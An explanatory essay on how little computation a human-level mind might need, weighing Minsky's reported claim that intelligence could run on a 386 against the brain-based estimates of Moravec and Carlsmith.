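# How little computation a mind might need, and Minsky's claim that intelligence could run on a 386

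## What it means to ask for the least computation

Artificial intelligence researchers don't know how slow a computer could be, or how little memory it could have, and still do the intellectual work of a capable adult if given the right program. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), who helped found the field, is credited with the claim that intelligence could run on a 386, a chip used in office and home computers in the late 1980s. Others have estimated, based on the human brain, that it would take a machine about a hundred million times faster.

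The answer matters outside computer science too. Steven Byrnes (2023) points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that governments would have a much better chance of monitoring human-level AI if it needed thousands of high-end chips in a data centre than if it ran on one gaming PC.

### The two chips

Intel's *Microprocessor Quick Reference Guide* dates the 80386 (or 386) to October 17, 1985, and its predecessor, the 80286 (or 286), to February 1982. A processor works in step with a clock, which in an early 386 ticked 16 million times a second (16 MHz). One instruction, such as adding two whole numbers or fetching a value from memory, took four or five ticks on average, so the chip could sustain three to four million instructions per second, according to Intel's *80386 Hardware Reference Manual* (1986). By 1989 Intel had a 33 MHz version that ran about eleven million.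 The slower 286 came in versions from 6 to 12.5 MHz, according to Intel's *80286 Hardware Reference Manual* (1987), and its measured speeds ranged from just under one million instructions per second to about 2.7 million. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, shows the computing power available to a single AI program staying at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990.

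Memory needs two figures, the amount a chip can address and the amount installed in the machine. A 386 can address four gigabytes. The first personal computer built around it, Compaq's Deskpro 386 of September 1986, cost $6,499 with one megabyte of memory and a 40-megabyte hard disk, and Compaq offered expansions up to ten megabytes. (A megabyte holds about a million characters, roughly one long novel.) A 286 can address 16 megabytes, but for most of its life few machines came with more than one. So "it fits on a 386" might mean that it fits in the one megabyte a buyer got in 1986, or in four gigabytes, which is about four thousand times as much.

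Neither chip had built-in hardware for arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Owners who needed a lot of it could buy a second chip, called a numeric coprocessor. Computers without one did this arithmetic in software, using sequences of ordinary instructions.

### MIPS and FLOP/s

That missing hardware complicates any comparison with newer machines, because people measure old computers in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, and new ones in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers that the computer stores as a string of digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation.

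Instructions vary in how much work they do, which is why engineers have long distrusted MIPS (millions of instructions per second) as a measure of speed. *MIPS, MOPS, and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a computer-architecture textbook, describes the VAX-11/780, a popular computer of the 1980s that people assumed ran at 1 MIPS. After four years, Joel Emer, who worked for its maker, measured it and found that it ran half a million instructions per second. People kept the 1-MIPS label anyway, and they rated later VAXes that ran three million instructions per second at 6 MIPS because they were six times as fast as the 11/780. The 33 MHz 386 also has two ratings, about 11 MIPS in its own instructions and 8 on the VAX scale.

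FLOP/s figures can also mislead, because manufacturers like to quote the peak. In 1989 Intel announced the i860 chip with a promised peak of 100 million FLOP/s. A rival computer with a peak of about 16 million was some 15% faster than the first i860 machines on standard test programs. In a report for NASA, MITRE thought that complaints about MIPS sometimes went too far, since the number is still useful for planning among machines of one kind. That doesn't help in comparing a 386 with a modern graphics card, which are very different kinds of machine.

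Converting between instructions per second and FLOP/s adds a further error. Suppose that a 386 without a coprocessor needs fifty ordinary instructions to perform one floating-point operation. At five million instructions per second, it then does a hundred thousand FLOP/s. But for a program that uses only whole numbers, one instruction may be worth about as much as one FLOP. The same chip therefore counts as anything from a hundred thousand to several million FLOP/s, depending on what it runs. An error of a factor of fifty is tolerable here because the rival answers differ by eight powers of ten.

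### Four things to fix first

If a program thinks as well as a person but takes a year to produce each sentence, does it have human-level intelligence? A program that produces a sentence every three seconds on a 2023 gaming graphics card could be this slow on a 386. The card does about 100 trillion operations per second, and a fast 386 does about 10 million. The 386 is therefore about ten million times slower. If it could work through the same operations one for one, with the data on a large enough disk, each sentence would take about thirty million seconds, just short of a year.

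The question of how little hardware a mind needs has a trivial answer unless we also specify how fast the mind must run. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that one simple machine can carry out any computation a program can describe, given enough time and storage. If any computer can think, then a 386 with enough disks can think, and so can a machine a million times slower. The interesting claim is that a 386 could think at about the speed of a person.

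Memory matters as much, because a program can often trade memory for speed. The extreme case is a giant look-up table, which lists every possible question with a good answer and does almost no computing. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, sets such tables aside as unrealistic. There are about 10^143 strings of a hundred letters and spaces, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so the table would be too large to store. A program can also save memory by computing more. Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of all the connections in his large brain simulation, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

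Disk storage also counts, and it makes the chips' memory limits less clear-cut. The 286 can directly address only 16 megabytes, but Intel also gives each user up to a gigabyte of virtual memory, most of which would sit on a disk until the program called for it. Disks are slow, and even ordinary memory takes time to read. The 386 at 16 MHz can move at most 32 megabytes per second, so reading a full four gigabytes once would take more than two minutes. A mind that had to consult everything it knew before each thought would be hopelessly slow on such a machine, but one that needed only a few pages of memory at a time might be fast enough.

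The least computation also depends on the level of ability required. A program can beat every human at chess and still be unable to write a letter. Byrnes sets a high standard, the ability to invent new science and technology at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. A lower and more common standard is the range of intellectual work that a capable adult can do, at about the same speed. From here on, "human-level" means this lower standard.

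The last question is whether to count learning. Most current AI systems are trained before they are used, through a long computation in which a program adjusts itself to many examples. Training compute is the computation used in that stage, and running compute is what the finished system uses while it thinks or answers. Training can take far more. Carlsmith cites an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and needed about 10^19, a billion times more, to learn how. If a fast 386 did one FLOP per instruction, which is a generous assumption, it could label a picture in about 17 minutes, but it would need about thirty thousand years to train the classifier.

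That ratio need not be a billion. Byrnes estimates that growing from a newborn into a competent engineer of twenty takes only about twenty times the computation that the engineer's brain does in a year of work. He quotes a comparable figure for AI of several hundred million, from the grant-maker Holden Karnofsky, and says he has no great explanation for the difference.

Minsky's claim makes most sense as a claim about running a program. Someone else may have produced the program, on any hardware and over any length of time, and the 386 only has to execute it. Execution still includes some learning, because capable adults pick up new facts and skills on the job and a human-level program has to do the same. The computation this learning takes counts as part of running the program.

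### Enough hardware, and too little

Once those four things are settled, the question has a definite answer, even if nobody knows it. That answer, called the floor here, is the least hardware on which any program could reach the stated level of ability at the stated speed.

Evidence about the minimum computation a mind needs comes in two kinds. A sufficiency result shows that some amount of hardware is enough, so the minimum is at or below that amount. One working example can show this. If somebody demonstrates a human-level program on a laptop, a laptop is enough, and we don't need a theory of intelligence to conclude that. A necessity result shows that less than some amount cannot be enough, so the minimum is at or above it. This is harder to show because no example can prove it. If a program fails on a 386, a cleverer one might still succeed. We can't test every program either, since the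 number of different ways to fill a 286's 16 megabytes has about forty million digits.

A necessity result, which shows that a task needs at least a certain amount of computation, must cover every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. This is easy to show for some tasks. A computer that runs a thousand instructions per second cannot check a million-character text for misprints in one second, whatever its program, because it would not have time to read the text. Nobody has an argument that simple for "the intellectual work of a capable adult", which does not break down into steps that every program must take.

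Byrnes has a story about video games that shows how far a sufficiency result can sit above the floor. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 MHz. A programmer who later set out to imitate it perfectly in software struggled to get the games up to full speed on a 3,000 MHz PC. Someone who knew only his program might have concluded that a PC needs 3,000 MHz to play Super Nintendo games. But looser imitations, with patches for particular games, had already run on 25 MHz PCs in the 1990s. (They were not exact to the last pixel, so it also matters here what counts as success.)

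Carlsmith notes the same asymmetry in work on the brain, where it is generally easier to show that an amount of computation is enough than that it is strictly required. The brain produces human-level thought, so whatever it computes must be enough, but a program need not work the same way. He warns that none of his methods directly gives the minimum.

### Three different floors

The definition of the floor covers any program, including those too strange or intricate for a human ever to think of. People who argue about minimum hardware often mean something narrower without saying so.

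In a conversation that Byrnes quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, distinguished between the computation the best possible program would need and the computation needed by the best program humans will ever find. He thought a superintelligence, meaning a mind far beyond any human one, could probably get human-level intelligence running at human speed on a 286. He would not be surprised if human programmers eventually got it running on a home computer from 1995, but he did not know whether getting fairly close would take a hundred years or a thousand. An ordinary Pentium processor of 1995 ran at up to 133 MHz, so even his figure for human programmers is only a few steps up from a 386.

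The first program that works may need vastly more computation than the minimum. Byrnes is not convinced, though, that the earliest human-level systems will be so wasteful that they barely run on the world's largest computer cluster. Far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, and a start-up or a university group might build one first with a better method. His estimates are for three years after it becomes widely known how to build a system of von Neumann's ability, when people have had time to make such systems more efficient.

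The first working program will need at least as much computation as the best one people ever find, which will need at least as much as the best one possible. Nobody knows how large the gaps are. If the first human-level system fills a data centre, that will show that a data centre is enough, but not that so much computation is necessary, so it will neither support nor refute Minsky's claim about the 386.

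These are the speeds that come up most often, rounded to powers of ten. The graphics card is Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, which Byrnes puts at 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The figure for the brain is the speed that Carlsmith thinks is more likely than not enough to match the brain.

| Hardware | Operations per second |
| --- | --- |
| 386 (33 MHz version) | about 10^7 instructions |
| Gaming graphics card, 2023 | about 10^14 FLOP |
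| Human brain, a common estimate | about 10^15 FLOP |

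## What Minsky said, and why he thought old computers were enough

There seems to be no first-hand source for the 386 remark, either a talk or interview in which Minsky names the chip or a recollection by someone who heard him do it. He may well have said it, because it fits what he told people for years. But the exact wording isn't strong evidence of what he thought, and a figure he gave in 1990 is about a thousand times the speed of a 386.

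The closest match to the 386 claim is second-hand. J. Storrs Hall wrote in his 2007 book *Beyond AI* that Minsky "keeps insisting" that the processing power people already had was adequate for AI. Hall was comparing estimates of what he called human equivalent processing power, in a passage he later reposted as the Foresight Institute's *HEPP*. To represent Minsky's opinion, Hall chose a figure himself: the speed of a top-end PC of the day, about 10^11 operations per second, or roughly ten thousand fast 386s. If Minsky kept saying that present-day computers were enough, he was talking about a different machine each time, and in the late 1980s the natural example would have been a 386.

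In print Minsky was more careful. In *Smart Machines* (1996), a chapter in a popular book about scientists and their ideas, he wrote that "our computers are powerful enough to simulate such artificial minds", provided that we can describe them clearly enough for programmers to program them. "Such" refers to the theories of Sigmund Freud, the child psychologist Jean Piaget and the gestalt psychologists, which Minsky thought were promising but too complex to test by watching people in a laboratory. He was therefore claiming that a computer of the mid-1990s could run a model of the mind as Freud or Piaget described it. This is weaker than claiming that it could do an adult's work, though "artificial minds" suggests that he meant more than a toy model. The computers were also faster than a 386. Expensive workstations reached 100 million instructions per second by the middle of the decade, according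 to Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004).

In a 1990 interview with WGBH, Boston's public television station, Minsky said he expected desktop machines to reach ten billion operations per second by 2000 or 2010. He wouldn't be surprised, he said, if that was enough hardware for "everything a human brain does". He thought the software might take another ten or twenty years, or come sooner.

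This remark seems to conflict with the 386 story, because the chip was already five years old and Minsky was talking about hardware that was still ten or twenty years away. He could still have believed both, since "everything a human brain does" includes seeing and walking, and the intellectual work of an adult may need less computation. He also didn't say that a slower machine would fail.

### A hundred rules for calculus, ten million for common sense

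Minsky's reasons go back to a surprise from the early years of AI, which he described to WGBH. Around 1960 his student James Slagle wrote a program for symbolic integration, the part of first-year calculus that involves finding a formula whose rate of change is a given formula. The program had about a hundred rules of thumb. Some were about calculus, some were about school algebra, and a dozen or so were for recognising when a problem was getting too complicated, so that the program would try something else. It got an A on an MIT exam, though Minsky added that it had not passed the whole calculus course. According to Moravec's chart, AI programs of that time ran on computers with about a tenth of the speed of a fast 386.

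Children's stories turned out to be far harder. A dictionary gives forty or fifty meanings for "take", and a reader has to find the right one to understand "John took a trip to Mexico". Minsky guessed that a beginner at chess needs about a hundred rules, while someone talking to a small child needs perhaps a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge, about shapes, time, greed, fear of the unknown and much else. He estimated that all of common sense amounts to about ten million items, but admitted that the number depends on what counts as an item. At ten characters each, they would take up 100 megabytes, two and a half times the capacity of the hard disk in Compaq's first 386 machine.

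Minsky concluded from this that understanding stories takes more kinds of program than calculus does, rather than vastly more computing. Slagle's program represented the world only as formulas, and the other successful programs of the period each relied on a single representation too. A person who meets a dog judges its size, guesses what it wants and wonders whether it will bite. Minsky thought that the brain keeps the knowledge for each of these in a different form, and that the hard part is getting the forms to work together.

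Minsky had seen this problem in the 1960s, when he and Seymour Papert were trying to build a robot that could see blocks and pick them up. One researcher's program looked for the edges of a block, and it failed when the light fell equally on two sides or when the edge it found was part of a pattern on the surface. Another looked for whole surfaces by their texture and shading. A program might find three or five blocks out of ten, and the next program would find different ones. Minsky and Papert decided to use ten fairly good vision programs instead of looking for one very good one. They would add what Minsky called managers, programs that learn which method works in which situation and switch when one gets stuck.

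His book *The Society of Mind* (1986) extends this to thought in general. In *Smart Machines* he called the brain a kludge, an engineer's word for something patched together from whatever parts solved the problem. He thought its functions depend on hundreds or even thousands of principles, and that many of its parts evolved to correct the failings of older ones. He blamed psychologists' failure to explain the mind on "physics envy", the hope of finding a few laws as powerful as Newton's.

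### From many methods to slow computers

Part of the reason old hardware might be enough is that good rules can replace a great deal of computation. Minsky gave WGBH the example of chess. A player typically has about thirty possible moves, and so does the opponent in reply, so looking two moves ahead means considering about a thousand possibilities, and looking six ahead means about a billion. A computer of the 1950s would have needed weeks to check them all. AI researchers spent about ten years finding ways to discard unpromising lines of play early, and they could then solve harder problems in the same time on the same machines.

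Minsky also doubted that a program would have to copy the brain in detail. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, a 1994 article for *Scientific American*, he pointed out that each system in a living thing has usually evolved to be insensitive to most of what happens in the smaller systems it depends on. Reproducing a working brain should therefore only require copying how each part affects the others. The article also argues that a lifetime's memories would fit on a compact disc, and that events in computer chips already happened millions of times faster than those in brain cells.

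Minsky's argument is roughly that a mind consists of hundreds of methods, none of them magical, along with managers that choose among them. Programmers have already written such methods for calculus and logic that ran on slow computers. At any moment, a mind needs only the methods that suit the situation. We still lack a design for the whole mind, and a faster computer doesn't supply one. The last steps of this argument are partly a reconstruction, since Minsky wrote in 1994 only that once we discover how the brain's "societies of agencies" work, we can put them inside computers too.

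Minsky explained AI's stall in terms of people and ideas. He told WGBH that the field had a dozen pretty good ways of representing knowledge, but that he wished a hundred people were working on the managers. He didn't think the problem was even very hard. The news story *Machines Must Use Their Common Sense* reports that he said in 2001 that AI had stalled because "very few people" were working on human-level intelligence, and that he was trying to organise a conference for about twenty people interested in common-sense reasoning.

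Two years later he posted a longer criticism of AI research on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups, in a thread started by a user called rick++ (2003) and titled *"father" of A.I. bashes kids*. He wrote that AI programs lacked common sense and that their programmers had made it almost impossible for them to examine their own performance. He then criticized the main schools of research in turn. Programs meant to learn from experience, which he called baby machines, started out with inadequate ways of learning. Systems based on logic were too precise to reason by analogy. Robot builders mostly wasted their students' time on loose connections and worn joints. He did not complain about slow computers in the post.

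### The network he couldn't afford

As a young man, Minsky built one of the first learning machines, which he later gave up. The machine, SNARC, was a neural network, a web of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. It had about four hundred vacuum tubes and forty magnetic clutches that turned its control knobs, and it could simulate a rat learning its way through a maze.

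Minsky said in *Smart Machines* that the machine took longer on harder problems, didn't seem to learn some problems at all, and sometimes did worse with a larger network. He told WGBH that it learned quickly at first but slowed down as it filled up, until it could make a new distinction only by forgetting an old one. He said it was a rather small machine, and he came to feel that it didn't have enough organisation to learn hard things. This led him to work from the top down, on explicit rules and ways of representing knowledge.

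But in 1981 he gave an interviewer a different reason. He had decided that random networks either were a bad idea or would need thousands or millions of neurons, and he couldn't afford to build a machine like that. So hardware was an obstacle to at least one way of making a mind, and he rejected it partly because of cost. His opinion that old computers were fast enough therefore applies to programs that somebody has designed, not to a large network left to organise itself.

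### McCarthy, Fredkin and Wiley

John McCarthy, a friend of Minsky's from graduate school who also helped found the field, held a similar view. He was Moravec's adviser in the early 1970s, and Moravec recalls him writing in many essays that existing computers were sufficient for human-level AI and that only some theoretical breakthroughs were missing, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. Moravec, who was trying to get a computer to see, thought the machines were hopelessly slow, but he describes McCarthy's view as the orthodoxy of the time. In an introduction to AI for general readers that he was revising in 2007, McCarthy still wrote that, in his opinion, the computers of thirty years earlier had been fast enough, if only people had known how to program them. That would mean the computers of about 1977, which makes his claim stronger than Minsky's about the 386.

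So was Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist at MIT. Philip Greenspun (2023), in *Remembering Ed Fredkin*, describes a conversation with him around 1980, when Greenspun was a student there. The best computer researchers could realistically hope for was the VAX-11/780, which cost about half a million dollars with eight megabytes of memory and ran at about a tenth of the speed of a fast 386, or less. Greenspun thought AI research was pointless until computers were a thousand times more powerful. Fredkin worried that a VAX might be enough for AI if someone discovered the secret. He wanted governments to license computers and AI research, because "a kid in Brazil" might find the secret, predict the stock market and become the most powerful person on the planet.

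Keith Wiley later made a similar claim in an essay about the Apple IIe, a 1983 home computer about thirty times slower than a fast 386. He argues that AI is mainly a software problem and could have run decades earlier on very weak machines. Part of his case compares insects and spiders with his own desktop computer, which he rates at up to 10,000 MIPS. Moravec puts an insect at 100 MIPS and the inventor Ray Kurzweil puts it at about 1,000, so by their figures the desktop had ten to a hundred times an insect's computing power, but nothing like a spider's abilities. This is decent evidence that software was lagging, but it depends on the estimate used. By Wiley's reading of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an insect needs 10,000 to 100,000 MIPS, so the desktop would at best have matched one.

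### No program and no count

Minsky's argument removes one reason for thinking that a mind needs enormous hardware, which is that the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. If a few hundred well-chosen methods can produce the same abilities, a program doesn't have to do the work of all those connections, and we can't infer much from their number about the least computation a mind needs.

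There is also a fairly good case that programs were the missing part. A reader who commented on Greenspun's page recalls that when AI researchers asked for faster machines, sceptics used to reply that if speed were the only problem, they should be able to build a computer that was very intelligent but slow. Nobody had built one. But this doesn't show how fast the missing programs would have run. Slow machines also make programs harder to find, since a researcher who waits a year for each sentence of output can't test many ideas.

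If knowledge is what limits AI, faster computers alone shouldn't make it much better. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in a 1998 exchange with Moravec that in fields limited by knowledge, there is no particular reason to expect AI's abilities to track the available computing power. Minsky's own history of the field doesn't fit this very well, because he says in *Smart Machines* that AI only really began to grow in the 1960s, "with the arrival of faster machines and larger memories". He could reply that the computers of the 1950s were too small and those of the 1960s were not, but he would then need to explain how much computing power is enough.

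His account has done badly as a forecast of how AI would arrive. The systems that can now discuss a children's story are neural networks that learned from huge amounts of text on hardware many millions of times faster than a 386. They are much closer to the baby machines he dismissed than to the managers he wanted. Greenspun concludes that he and Fredkin were both wrong about the VAX if a modern graphics card is the minimum for intelligence. But the fact that today's programs run on such a card doesn't show that intelligence requires one.

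Minsky had no program of his own to show. CYC, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team typed in common-sense knowledge by hand, was the closest thing to a test of one part of his plan. In 2003, Minsky judged that it still had far too little of this knowledge to compete with a two- or three-year-old child.

Minsky had not counted the operations a mind would need either, and he knew there was no theory for doing so. When researchers announced that a neural network had learned to pronounce written words, he replied that the problem was probably easier than they had thought. He told WGBH that they got angry when they should have come up with a theory to show that the problem was hard. The same objection applies to his own claim, because without such a theory nobody can say that common sense is easy enough for a 386.

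Minsky's own figures leave open whether a 386 would be fast enough. He told WGBH that a mind might have about four hundred submachines working on different aspects of a problem, and he wrote in 1994 that the brain always runs several scenarios in parallel. If all four hundred had to run constantly, a fast 386 could give each one 25,000 instructions per second. That might be enough for Slagle's calculus rules, but not for a program that looks for the edges of blocks. Even a coarse picture of 256 by 256 dots has about 65,000 dots, so going over it once at one instruction per dot would take more than two and a half seconds. If only four submachines had to run at a time, the edge-finder could use nearly forty instructions per dot each second, which might just be enough for a crude method.

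## Moravec's case that early computers were far too slow

Hans Moravec's work on computer vision at Stanford made him the main opponent of the view that Minsky and McCarthy shared. The PDP-10 he used ran just under one million instructions per second, about a tenth the speed of a fast 386.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, estimated that computers of the time were too slow by a factor of about a million. He started with the time needed to subtract the average brightness of the surroundings from each dot in a picture. A tightly written program on the PDP-10 took at least ten seconds to do this for 256 by 256 dots, so a picture of a million dots would take 160 seconds. He assumed that the human visual system does the equivalent of a thousand such operations on each image and handles ten images a second. That makes 10,000 operations per second, or 1.6 million times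 the PDP-10's rate. He cut this ratio to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of the picture. A separate estimate for the whole brain, based on the number of neurons and how often they can fire, came to about a million PDP-10s.

Moravec argued for faster machines by analogy with flight. An aircraft with a weak engine is very hard to get off the ground, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, and its builders can then improve the wings by testing them. He thought AI researchers were stuck looking for methods that needed little computation and might not exist. With more computing power, they could try crude methods and see what worked.

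McCarthy (1976), in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, still believed that existing computers were fast enough, and he thought that current ideas might fail even with a billion times more computing power. Using Moravec's figures, he calculated that a thousand operations at 160 seconds each take 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should be able to analyse one picture fully in about two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If only speed was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate vision on a single picture. Nobody could, which is good evidence that researchers lacked methods as well as speed.

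### From the retina to the brain

Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the best-known version. The retina was a firmer basis because biologists understand it better than most of the nervous system, and robot vision programs already did something similar to part of its work. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through layers of other cells to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell covers one small patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion).

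A million patches, each checked about ten times a second, make ten million detections per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. That is already about ninety fast 386s. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams and the retina, by Moravec's figure, 0.02 grams. The ratio is 75,000, which he rounds up to 100,000. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per gram as the retina does, the total is

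1,000,000 patches × 10 per second × 100 instructions × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions per second,

or 100 million MIPS. A fast 386 falls short of this by a factor of about nine million.

Moravec's estimate assumes efficient programs that reproduce what about a thousand neurons do together. It allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons only a thousand instructions per second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate neurons individually.

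The calculation multiplies four numbers, so a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer tenfold. The estimate for the brain is 10 million MIPS if a detection takes ten instructions, and a billion if it takes a thousand. Even if all four numbers are ten times too high, the answer is 10,000 MIPS, about nine hundred times the speed of a fast 386. Anyone who thinks a 386 is enough has to reject the method, because no ordinary mistake in the inputs would bring the estimate down to a 386's speed.

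The ratio of brain to retina is probably the easiest input to dispute. Carlsmith collects several alternatives, including a much heavier retina of 0.4 grams. Applied to Moravec's 1,000 MIPS, they give these totals:

| Basis for the ratio | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain, in MIPS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass, with a retina of 0.02 g | about 100,000 times | 100 million |
| Mass, with a retina of 0.4 g | about 4,000 times | 4 million |
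| Energy use | about 4,000 times | 4 million |
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 to 10 million |
| Number of connections between neurons | 100,000 to 1 million times | 100 million to 1 billion |

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which also includes Hanson (1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg preferred to count neurons. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be too small, but he had the direction wrong, since counting neurons gives a lower ratio and therefore a lower total. Moravec had used neuron counts in the 1980s and got a tenth of his later figure. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and one large neuron with thousands of connections might do the work of dozens of small ones.

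The retina may also be a poor sample. It may do an unusual amount of computing per gram, because vision matters so much for survival and the retina has to be so thin. The rest of the brain would then be less efficient, and 100 million MIPS would be too high. Moravec accepted this possibility but replied that the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so better designs may have evolved there, in which case his figure is too low. Carlsmith notes that the retina probably learns less than the rest of the brain and has fewer connections and feedback loops, which if anything favours a higher figure.

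Moravec's 1,000 MIPS also leaves out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating the path of moving objects and adapting to changes in light. Newer neural networks that predict the signals of individual ganglion cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover a whole retina, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith treats this as weak evidence because nobody has established how large such a network needs to be. He also points out that programs that recognise objects in colour pictures, which the retina can't do, use only about 10^10 FLOP/s.

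### Thirty years at one MIPS

If slow computers were the problem, AI should have improved much more between 1960 and 1990, when general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold. Moravec's explanation is that AI researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. They worked on ageing PDP-10s in the 1970s, $100,000 VAXes in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations by the mid-1980s. All of these ran at about 1 MIPS, a hundredth of what he thought it would take to match a housefly. He told Hanson that lack of money was the main reason, but that McCarthy and others had also taught generations of students that they didn't need more power.

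After 1990 the power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, reports that in 1980 the Stanford Cart, a robot with a television camera, took five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course. In the early 1990s robots with 10 MIPS could map corridors as they drove, and by 2000 his own group's robots were using 1,000 MIPS to build detailed three-dimensional maps. Similarly, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed letter detectors at 10 MIPS, but above 100 MIPS they could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

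This is fairly strong evidence that slow hardware held back work on seeing and hearing, but weaker evidence that it held back work on reasoning. Hanson objected that many AI researchers had avoided the fields on Moravec's list because they thought slow computers limited progress there.

One of Moravec's own examples suggests that speed mattered less for reasoning. In 1996 a theorem-proving program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and settled an algebra conjecture that had been open for sixty years. A fast 386 with enough memory could have done the same work in a little over five months, so someone with the right program could have had the proof years earlier.

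Hanson also asked why, if computing power limits progress, it wouldn't help to fire most researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a thousand researchers start with 100 MIPS each, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. The researchers would have the hardware in year 20. If the funders kept only ten researchers and spent the savings on computers, the hardware would be ready in year 14, but he didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

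Moravec's history therefore measures what it takes to find programs, which is many failed attempts by many people on machines fast enough to make each attempt quick. Running the best program might take far less computing power. McCarthy allowed for this in 1976, when he granted that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's millionfold increase in power. In his essay, Moravec predicted that faster machines would first produce "inefficient kludges", which would then help to improve themselves.

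### Cheap machines in the 2020s

Moravec's first forecasts were far too early. In 1976 he thought a million dollars would buy enough computing power for a human-level machine within ten years. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) expected this power to be inexpensive by the end of the century and truly smart machines to exist by 2010. By 1998 he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power and moved his forecast later. He then predicted that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030 and that machines suitable for humanlike robots would cost about $1,000 in the 2020s.

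The later hardware forecast has held up well. Hall had expected $1,000 machines of roughly this power in about 2020, but in 2009 he wrote on the Foresight Institute's site that graphics chips were arriving sooner. About $500 already bought a couple of trillion operations per second. Byrnes's 2023 gaming card reaches 83% of Moravec's figure if one FLOP counts as one instruction. That count is generous because a graphics card is fast only when it can do the same operation on many numbers at once, and Moravec was thinking of general-purpose computers.

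Moravec predicted the hardware better than what people would do with it. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, Moravec (1995) expected general-purpose robots with the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, and robots that could reason like people only in the 2030s. Nothing like the reptilian robots was on sale in 2010, and programs that could write a passable essay arrived before robots that could reliably tidy a kitchen. He did foresee how such programs would be made. In 1998 he wrote that manufacturers would train them on computers perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robot's own, then copy the result into every robot.

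Cheap hardware became available when Moravec predicted, but that doesn't confirm his estimate of how much computation a mind needs. In 2023 nobody had a program that could run on a single gaming card and do what a capable adult can.

### Seeing and adding

Moravec (2000), in *Ripples and Puddles*, disputed the claim that computers were already fast enough and only the programs were missing. He allowed that this could seem plausible for reasoning but called it "preposterous for sensing". He is right about eyesight at full resolution, for which a faster computer is close to provably necessary. Processing a million image points ten times a second means handling ten million values per second, and a fast 386 runs only about eleven million instructions per second. It could barely fetch each value and would have almost no instructions left to compare it with its neighbours. A program could save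 work by looking at only a small part of each picture, but it would not do everything the retina does.

But a mind may not need vision. Blind people do every kind of intellectual work, and a page of text holds only a few thousand characters. The limit on what a 386 can see is therefore weak evidence about whether it could hold a conversation or plan a budget.

Moravec rates a person's general ability to do arithmetic at under a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction per second. By his figures, the same brain does the equivalent of 10^14 instructions per second at the tasks it evolved for. He explains that a person doing arithmetic uses billions of neurons that evolved for vision and movement and are very bad at calculating. A program that added numbers by imitating those neurons would be extremely wasteful.

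Much of Moravec's disagreement with Minsky is about whether an adult's intellectual work is more like seeing or more like adding. Minsky could cite Slagle's calculus program, which needed about a hundred rules. Moravec thought Minsky's side had captured only the conscious part of thought. He told Hanson that most of our intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second, along with terabytes of accumulated knowledge. He wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that even a geometric proof depends on a deep ability to see shapes and their symmetries. This is a plausible account of how people find proofs, but the program EQP found one without being able to see.

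Moravec conceded in that essay that his estimate assumes a program that imitates the brain a few hundred neurons at a time, at the scale of its edge detectors. A program that reproduced larger pieces of the brain's work in its own way could need less computing, though it would be harder to find. He wrote that such programs could perhaps give existing computers humanlike intelligence. He was comparing the brain with personal computers of about 100 MIPS, each about as powerful as nine fast 386s. But he also thought it possible that even the most efficient program would need many times the power of a PC, and that devising it would be beyond human ability.

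## Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation, and the gaming PC

Moravec estimated the brain's computation by scaling up from one small piece of the nervous system. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith estimated it in four ways, including counting the signals that pass between the brain's cells. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when AI might match people. His training was in philosophy, so he consulted more than thirty experts, most of them neuroscientists.

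Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do any task as well as the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. The million-fold gap between these figures gives some idea of his uncertainty. The lower figure is about a hundred million times what a fast 386 can do.

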